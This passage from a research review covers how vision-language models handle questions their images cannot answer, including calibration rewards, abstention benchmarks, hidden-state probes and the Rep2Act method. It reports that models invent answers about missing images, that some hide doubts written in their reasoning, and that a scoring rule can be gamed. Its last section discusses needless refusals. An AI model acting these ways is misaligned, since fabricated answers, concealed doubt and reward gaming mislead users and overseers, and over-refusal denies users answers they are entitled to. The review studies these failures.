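The honest best answer is the sole winner only in the last row. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced this reward for language models, with a proof that it leads to accurate and well-calibrated answers. The proof also covers other bounded proper scoring rules. It doesn't cover the logarithmic rule, whose penalty for a confident error has no limit, and Tan and colleagues show that a model can still game that rule when a point is added for correctness. In the experiments of *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the combined reward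 improved it. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) adapted the idea to VLMs. A VLM can misread the image or reason badly about what it saw, so the model outputs separate confidences for its visual perception and its reasoning. Its confidence in the answer is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. The reward is correctness minus two Brier terms, one for this overall confidence and one for the visual confidence.

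No label records whether the model interpreted the image correctly, so for the visual term Xiao and colleagues measure how much the model's output probabilities change when they mask 80% of the image, and how sharply those probabilities favour particular words. Averaged over thirteen benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098 for a 4B model and from 0.401 to 0.071 for an 8B one, while the best rival methods reached about 0.17. Accuracy also rose. Most of the benchmarks are mathematics and other reasoning problems that have an answer, so these results don't show whether the model would abstain when the car is missing.

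### Scoring abstention without confidence

Confidence-weighted accuracy needs token probabilities, which many companies don't release. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, mention this limitation and propose a score that needs only the text of the replies. They made pairs of videos of physical events, such as falling balls, in which one video shows the outcome and the other hides it or stops too early. Their Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS) is

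$$\text{PECS} = \text{Acc} \times \max(0,\ \text{AbsRec} - \text{FalseAbs})$$

Acc is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. AbsRec is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and FalseAbs is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. A model with 70% accuracy that abstains on 40% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones scores 0.7 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.21.

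PECS is clearly better than the accuracy score of *Certainly Uncertain* at penalizing models that always abstain or never abstain. Both kinds of model score zero on PECS. On the accuracy score, a model that always abstains scores about 50%, and one that never abstains can score as much if it answers every answerable question correctly.

Despite its name, PECS doesn't measure calibration. A hesitant model and an overconfident one get the same PECS if they give the same replies. It is a good replacement for plain accuracy on a benchmark of this kind, but a user who wants to know how much to trust a particular answer still needs a confidence figure.

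### How good are the confidence signals?

A score based on confidence is only as informative as the confidence itself. Wang and colleagues tested many confidence signals on photographs and questions from blind users. They measured how often a signal showed more uncertainty for a problematic item than for a clean one (50% is chance). One of the best signals was semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. With the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it ranked the pair correctly 85% of the time for bad photographs, 89% for badly posed questions and 80% for cross-modal problems, most of which are ambiguous questions. Cross-modal problems were the hardest to detect for eight of the nine models.

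P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true, did much worse. It is similar to the yes/no check in *Certainly Uncertain*. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the figures were 27%, 26% and 43%, so the model was usually *more* confident on the problematic items. However, Wang and colleagues had not stored this model's answers, and their prompt contained only the question, so this did not test whether the model can judge its own answer.

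The prompts for the five other open-weight models did include the answer. For these models, P(True) was below chance in eight of fifteen comparisons, including all three for Gemma 4 12B, but Qwen3.5-9B reached 77% on badly posed questions.

Even the low figures don't prove that the check fails, because the test compares problematic inputs with clean ones, while a confidence score should distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 4 12B refused to answer 71% of the questions about bad photographs, compared with 3% of those about clean ones. A model that says a photograph is too blurry, and is confident that this is true, is behaving well, and confidence-weighted accuracy would rightly reward it. The refusals also helped a very crude signal, the length of the answer, which alone identified bad photographs 87% of the time for Gemma 4 12B, compared with 77% for semantic entropy.

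Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which doesn't require token probabilities. When Xuan and colleagues tried this in 2025, most models were overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images from many academic subjects, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.321. OpenAI's o3, which can work with the image during its reasoning, was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.047.

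A model with a low ECE may still state a confidence that depends little on what it has just written. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* by replacing a model's description of the image, its reasoning or its answer with a different version and asking for its confidence again. The confidence of the 4B Qwen3-VL model hardly changed in about 40% of cases with a new description, 58% to 72% with a new answer, and about 20% with new reasoning. After training with VL-Calibration, confidence was even less sensitive to all three changes.

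Expressions of doubt in the model's reasoning did not consistently lower its confidence either. Yang and colleagues compared its confidence just before and just after phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck". When they hid the entire reasoning from the model, its confidence did not fall as expected, and for the VL-Calibration versions it rose slightly on average.

Confidence can reasonably stay the same when two descriptions of an image are equally good, so Yang and colleagues also compared correct versions with ones that contained a deliberate error. On average, the correct version raised confidence by only five to eight percentage points, with or without VL-Calibration.

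They suggest that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. Its confidence would then help in deciding which questions to pass to a person. VL-Calibration made confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones overall, but confidence based on difficulty is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is wrong.

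## Whether training helps, and whether models know more than they say

Chandu and colleagues also used their dataset to train Qwen-VL-Chat, one of the open-weight models they had tested. They compared three training methods with the confidence threshold, which needs no training.

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues a model's training on questions paired with the desired answers. For a question about the material of a spoon that software has removed from the photograph, the desired answer is "I don't know". In *R-tuning*, the model first answers the training questions. Researchers replace the correct answer with "I don't know" wherever the model was wrong, then fine-tune it on the revised set. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it would have got wrong, even when the image contains the answer. *Preference optimization* uses two answers to each question and makes the better one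 more likely relative to the other. The better answer to the spoon question is "Metal" if the spoon is in the picture and "I don't know" if it has been removed.

Any extra training can change a model, so the fair comparison is with a model trained by the same method on ordinary data. For this comparison, Chandu and colleagues used LLaVA's training data, which has few unanswerable questions. In the table, the expected calibration error (ECE) covers only unanswerable questions.

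| Method | Training data | Accuracy (%) | Confidence-weighted accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 63.87 | 13.45 | 0.79 |
| Confidence threshold | None | 66.91 | 18.48 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning | LLaVA | 62.61 | 14.44 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuning | New | 78.59 | 49.35 | 0.31 |
| R-tuning | LLaVA | 67.11 | 17.28 | 0.75 |
| R-tuning | New | 78.26 | 45.58 | 0.37 |
| Preference optimization | New | 69.30 | 19.44 | 0.78 |

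Fine-tuning on the new questions raised accuracy by almost 15 points, while fine-tuning on LLaVA's data lowered it slightly, so the gain comes from the new questions. R-tuning added about four points on LLaVA's data, probably because relabelling the model's errors supplied examples of abstention that the data lacked. It made no real difference on the new data, which already has plenty of such examples.

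Preference optimization did much worse, perhaps because of how the researchers chose the preferred and rejected answers. They took one from each half of a contrastive pair (an answerable question and its unanswerable partner). This works for the spoon example, where the question stays the same. But in the caption-based categories the two questions differ, so the rejected answer to "How many calories in this meal?" would be "English meal", the answer to the other question. A model can learn to avoid that answer without learning anything about when to abstain.

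The drop in ECE from 0.79 to 0.31 was measured only on unanswerable questions, where a model that refused everything with full confidence would have an ECE of zero. The drop therefore shows that the fine-tuned model refused more of these questions, or was more confident when it did, but not that its confidence became a better guide to whether its ordinary answers were correct.

Refusing more often can't explain the rise in accuracy, since half of the test questions have an answer. Clues in the wording, such as "will" and "exact", might explain part of it, since the training questions probably contain the same ones. Accuracy rose by 18 points in the aleatoric categories, which are entirely caption-based, but by 12 in the epistemic ones, which include the edited photographs. Learning some of these clues could explain the difference, though the aleatoric questions may simply be easier to learn.

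The 2024 version of the paper also reports large gains for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but those figures are inconsistent. It lists the model's total confidence-weighted accuracy after training on the new data as 42.50, whereas the category averages imply about 52. The totals for Qwen-VL-Chat match their averages.

### Transfer to other benchmarks

Questions from other datasets are a better test of whether the model has learned to abstain. The next table gives scores for Qwen-VL-Chat after fine-tuning. Higher is better except on MMHal-Bench, where the score is the share of answers that contain a hallucination, a statement the image doesn't support.

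| Benchmark | Untrained | LLaVA data | New data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA (altered questions and images) | 41.32 | 38.01 | 60.65 | 59.70 |
| TDIUC (questions about absent objects) | 95.10 | 93.18 | 99.64 | 99.20 |
| MMHal-Bench (hallucination) | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 81.30 | 85.61 | 86.31 | 85.78 |
| AMBER (objects, attributes and relations) | 87.70 | 86.80 | 81.30 | 85.90 |
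| VizWiz (blind users' photographs) | 66.85 | 65.61 | 68.40 | 67.44 |
| VQAv2 (ordinary questions) | 72.96 | 77.26 | 69.77 | 77.32 |

The gain on UNK-VQA is the best evidence that the training transfers, because people wrote the original questions and the control got worse. The final score is still modest, since a program that always refused to answer would score 54% on the full UNK-VQA, and probably somewhat less without the ambiguous questions.

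The evidence on hallucination is weaker. The POPE score rose by five points, but LLaVA's data alone produced more than four of them. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so its improvement amounts to about three answers. The new data clearly hurt performance on AMBER. Chandu and colleagues suspect this is because their dataset has no unanswerable questions about the attributes and relations of objects that don't exist.

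Training on the new data alone also lowered the VQAv2 score by three points. The cause is unclear because the score doesn't separate needless refusals from wrong answers, but mixing in LLaVA's data removed the loss and kept nearly all of the gain on UNK-VQA. This is the paper's most useful practical result, since it shows that a model can learn to abstain more often without getting worse at ordinary questions. The model may not have become aware of what it can't see, however, because learning which kinds of question call for "I don't know" would produce much the same scores.

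### Newer models, same failure

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 12,158 unanswerable questions about 2,334 images. On average, the models refused only 21.3% of the questions. Model size explains little of the variation in refusal rates. Llama-3.2-90B refused most often, at 55.3%, and QVQ-72B, which is nearly as large, refused least often, at 7.4%, while a model with 4.2 billion parameters refused 30%.

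The 21.3% is not an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use, because Zhu and colleagues started with a larger pool of questions and kept only those that at least three of five strong models tried to answer. About a third of the questions are also subjective or philosophical, such as whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of all living beings, and offering an opinion on such a question is hardly making something up. The benchmark also has no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

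TRAPSBench, the video benchmark by Pramono and colleagues, avoids the last problem because a model that always abstains scores zero. It has 1,404 pairs. In some pairs, one video stops early or hides the outcome behind a wall. Others use the complete video twice, once with a question that can't be answered, such as one about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of 16 models, at 0.292, and abstained on 49% of the unanswerable items. When the prompt told models to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro with reduced reasoning scored highest, at 0.568. Its abstention rate rose from 30% to 86%, and its accuracy on answerable items hardly changed. GPT-5's abstention rate at high reasoning effort rose from 10% to 57%. Wang and Nalisnick had already found in *Vision language models can implicitly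 quantify aleatoric uncertainty* that models could identify ambiguous inputs if the instructions allowed them to output "Unknown".

Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 wrong answers from each of six models, and 87% to 99% of them described things that were not in the video. Someone who asks where a ball will land, and shows a video that stops early, may want a prediction, but that would excuse only a forecast labelled as one. Models were also about four times as likely to detect a problem in the question as one in the video, which is another reason to distrust high scores on questions whose wording reveals the label.

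He and Chen show the contrast between prompts most clearly, using the 300 test questions of their benchmark VAD-R. They gave each model only the image and the question, and then separately asked it to judge, yes or no, whether the question was answerable.

| | Eight open models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unanswerable questions when asked directly | 11.4% | 16.3% |
| Identified unanswerable questions when asked to judge | 78.0% | 94.9% |
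| Answered answerable questions when asked directly | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Accepted answerable questions when asked to judge | 77.2% | 68.4% |

Some of the improvement comes from the models saying no more often, as the last row indicates. That can't explain all of it, because overall accuracy on the balanced test rose from 56% to 78% for the open models and from 57% to 82% for the closed ones.

### Tests with no image at all

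AI companies have tested a cruder version of the problem by asking models about an image without providing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such a test with CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, and the thinking version of GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed, such as an image, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

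That improvement was somewhat fragile. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was more likely than earlier models to make up answers when images were missing. OpenAI traced this partly to prompts with strict demands such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of abstaining. The prompt's writer is also partly responsible, because an integer leaves no room for a caveat.

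According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, a researcher named Vohra analysed almost 11,700 responses from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to questions about X-rays, brain scans and skin images that were not attached. The models declined to answer 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%.

Asadi and colleagues introduced the term "mirage" for confident answers of this kind, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that they are often correct. According to a report in The Decoder on the mirage research, GPT-5.1 scored higher when researchers silently removed the image than when they told it to guess. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model used the picture.

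Noticing that an image is missing also seems to be a different skill from noticing that it lacks the answer. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) gave nine open-weight models blank images. Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72%. But on TRAPSBench, with an ordinary prompt, Qwen3-VL models abstained on only 12% to 19% of the videos in which a wall hid the outcome, and GPT-5 at high effort abstained on 6%. Training on missing images appears to have solved the easier problem of recognizing them, but not most of the harder problem of recognizing when a visible scene lacks the answer. These results come from different tests, and all these models now have successors, but two unrelated model families show the same gap.

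An edited photograph lies between the two cases. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested ten models on photographs edited to remove an essential part of something, and found that models often reported the missing part as visible. The dataset is small and meant only to show that the problem exists.

### What hidden states reveal

While a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. If these numbers differ systematically between answerable and unanswerable questions, they contain information relevant to whether a question can be answered, even if the model's reply doesn't reflect it.

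He and Chen looked for such a difference in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They averaged the hidden states for answerable and for unanswerable training questions, drew a line from one average to the other, and measured where new questions fell along it. At one late layer, just before the model answered directly, an answerable question ranked above an unanswerable one 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. They had computed the line from prompts that asked the model to *judge* answerability, so much the same signal is present whether or not the prompt asks for that judgment. Wording clues are an unlikely explanation, since He and Chen had filtered VAD-R to remove them.

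Pramono and colleagues ran a harder test of generality by training a simple classifier on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B for one type of video and testing it on another. A classifier that had only learned to detect a wall would fail on videos without one. The best score, 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, came from training on hidden outcomes and testing on intact videos with impossible questions. The score was still 0.87 when they used only items on which the model had made up an answer. Other combinations scored as low as 0.57, and the researchers used the test labels to pick the best layer for each combination, so all these scores are somewhat inflated.

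A classifier can also find information that the model itself never uses. To check for this, Pramono and colleagues took the average difference in hidden states between unanswerable and answerable videos and added it at a single layer while the model answered questions about *answerable* videos. With a prompt that allowed abstention, Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate rose from 11% to 54%. With the ordinary prompt, it rose only from 0% to 1%. The signal can therefore influence the reply, but in this model the ordinary prompt almost completely prevents that. LLaVA-Video-7B's rate rose from 13% to 50% even with the ordinary prompt.

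### Rep2Act

He and Chen built a training method, Rep2Act, to connect the internal signal to the reply. The model has to commit to a decision, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, before it writes its reasoning and its answer. The decision combines two probabilities:

$$P(A) = \alpha\,P_{\text{hidden}}(A) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{word}}(A)$$

A small classifier computes *P*<sub>hidden</sub> from the hidden states, and *P*<sub>word</sub> is the model's probability of writing "A" rather than "U". Setting α to 0.5 averages the two, and the model answers if the average is at least 0.5. For example, if *P*<sub>hidden</sub> is 0.2 and *P*<sub>word</sub> is 0.6, the average is 0.4 and the model abstains.

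Training pushes the model to score the correct letter, "A" or "U", above the other by a set margin. It also makes the correct reasoning and answer more likely after the right letter than after the wrong one, because a model may otherwise write "U" and then answer anyway. On VAD-R, the 3B model rightly answered or rightly declined 86.33% of questions after training, up from 56.67%. When these two parts of the training were left out, the figure was 73%. Scores on three ordinary benchmarks fell by less than half a point.

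He and Chen also checked whether the content of the replies was correct. A rival method uses a probe to detect unanswerable questions and starts its replies to these with a fixed apology ending in "because", which the original model then completes. With this method, the 3B model chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, but only 26% of its replies were correct in content, compared with 30% for the untrained model. It often gave invented reasons for refusing.

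Rep2Act transfers poorly to UNK-VQA, where accuracy at choosing between answering and abstaining rose only from 50.64% to 55.38%. A program that always refuses would score 54%. The internal scores were almost as weak, ranking an answerable question above an unanswerable one 58% of the time. If models had a general sense that an image doesn't contain the answer, a classifier trained on VAD-R should have detected it more reliably in UNK-VQA. UNK-VQA's labels may partly explain the poor result, but for now the claim that models "know" when to abstain holds only for particular kinds of question.

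### Which failures are dishonest?

A model that answers "Metal" when there is no spoon may have one of several faults. Its hidden states may be the same for both photographs, so it cannot tell them apart. It may be miscalibrated and assign 95% confidence to answers that are right half the time. Or its hidden states may encode that the spoon is missing, and it may even say so when asked whether the question is answerable, but its ordinary reply leaves this out.

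These faults can occur together, but they need different remedies. Training a model to report more accurate confidence won't help it distinguish the photographs, while a model that already distinguishes them may need only a better prompt. Miscalibration can also arise without a trick question. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), replacing images with detailed descriptions made models severely overconfident, although the descriptions kept most of the content.

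Zhu and colleagues define honesty as both knowing one's limits and faithfully expressing what one knows, and they measure it by the refusal rate. This stretches the word, because it makes a model dishonest if it is unaware of its limits, while someone who sincerely thinks there is a spoon is mistaken rather than lying. OpenAI's narrower definition of deception requires the reply to misrepresent the model's internal reasoning or its actions.

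The clearest cases under that definition are replies that hide a doubt the model had written down. When models answered but should have abstained, Pramono and colleagues found such doubts in 17% to 24% of the reasoning texts they examined. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL wrote down the most doubts, but it abstained less often than the version without reasoning. It seems fair to call such replies dishonest, whatever in training caused them.

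It is less fair when the only evidence is a probe. A person can have a fact in memory and not think of it when answering, and we would call that careless. He and Chen suggest an equally ordinary cause, that training mostly rewards producing an answer. Hong and Quan call the same pattern "visual sycophancy", which implies a wish to please that their blank-image test can't detect.

A model that writes "the chart shows a steady rise" when it received no chart has misrepresented what it did, even if its reasoning expressed no doubt. OpenAI's missing-image test for GPT-5.2 measured whether the model attempted an answer, so it counted made-up descriptions together with bare guesses, in which the model doesn't claim to have seen an image. Tests of honesty would be more informative if they scored the two separately.

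### The cost of refusing too much

Asking every model to judge answerability first would prevent many invented answers, but VAD-R suggests it would also cause many needless refusals. If one question in ten is unanswerable, which is probably closer to ordinary use than VAD-R's half, then out of 100 questions the closed models would catch about eight more of the ten unanswerable ones than when they answer directly. They would also reject about 27 more of the 90 answerable ones. This is worthwhile only if an invented answer is more than three times as bad as a needless refusal, which is plausible for a diagnosis but doubtful for the colour of a car.

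Allowing a model to abstain seems to do less harm than forcing it to give a verdict. On TRAPSBench, telling Gemini 3.1 Pro that it could say "I don't know" raised its abstention on unanswerable items from 30% to 83%, while needless abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. The same instruction caused more needless abstentions in weaker models, and Gemma 4 E4B refused about a quarter of the questions it could have answered.
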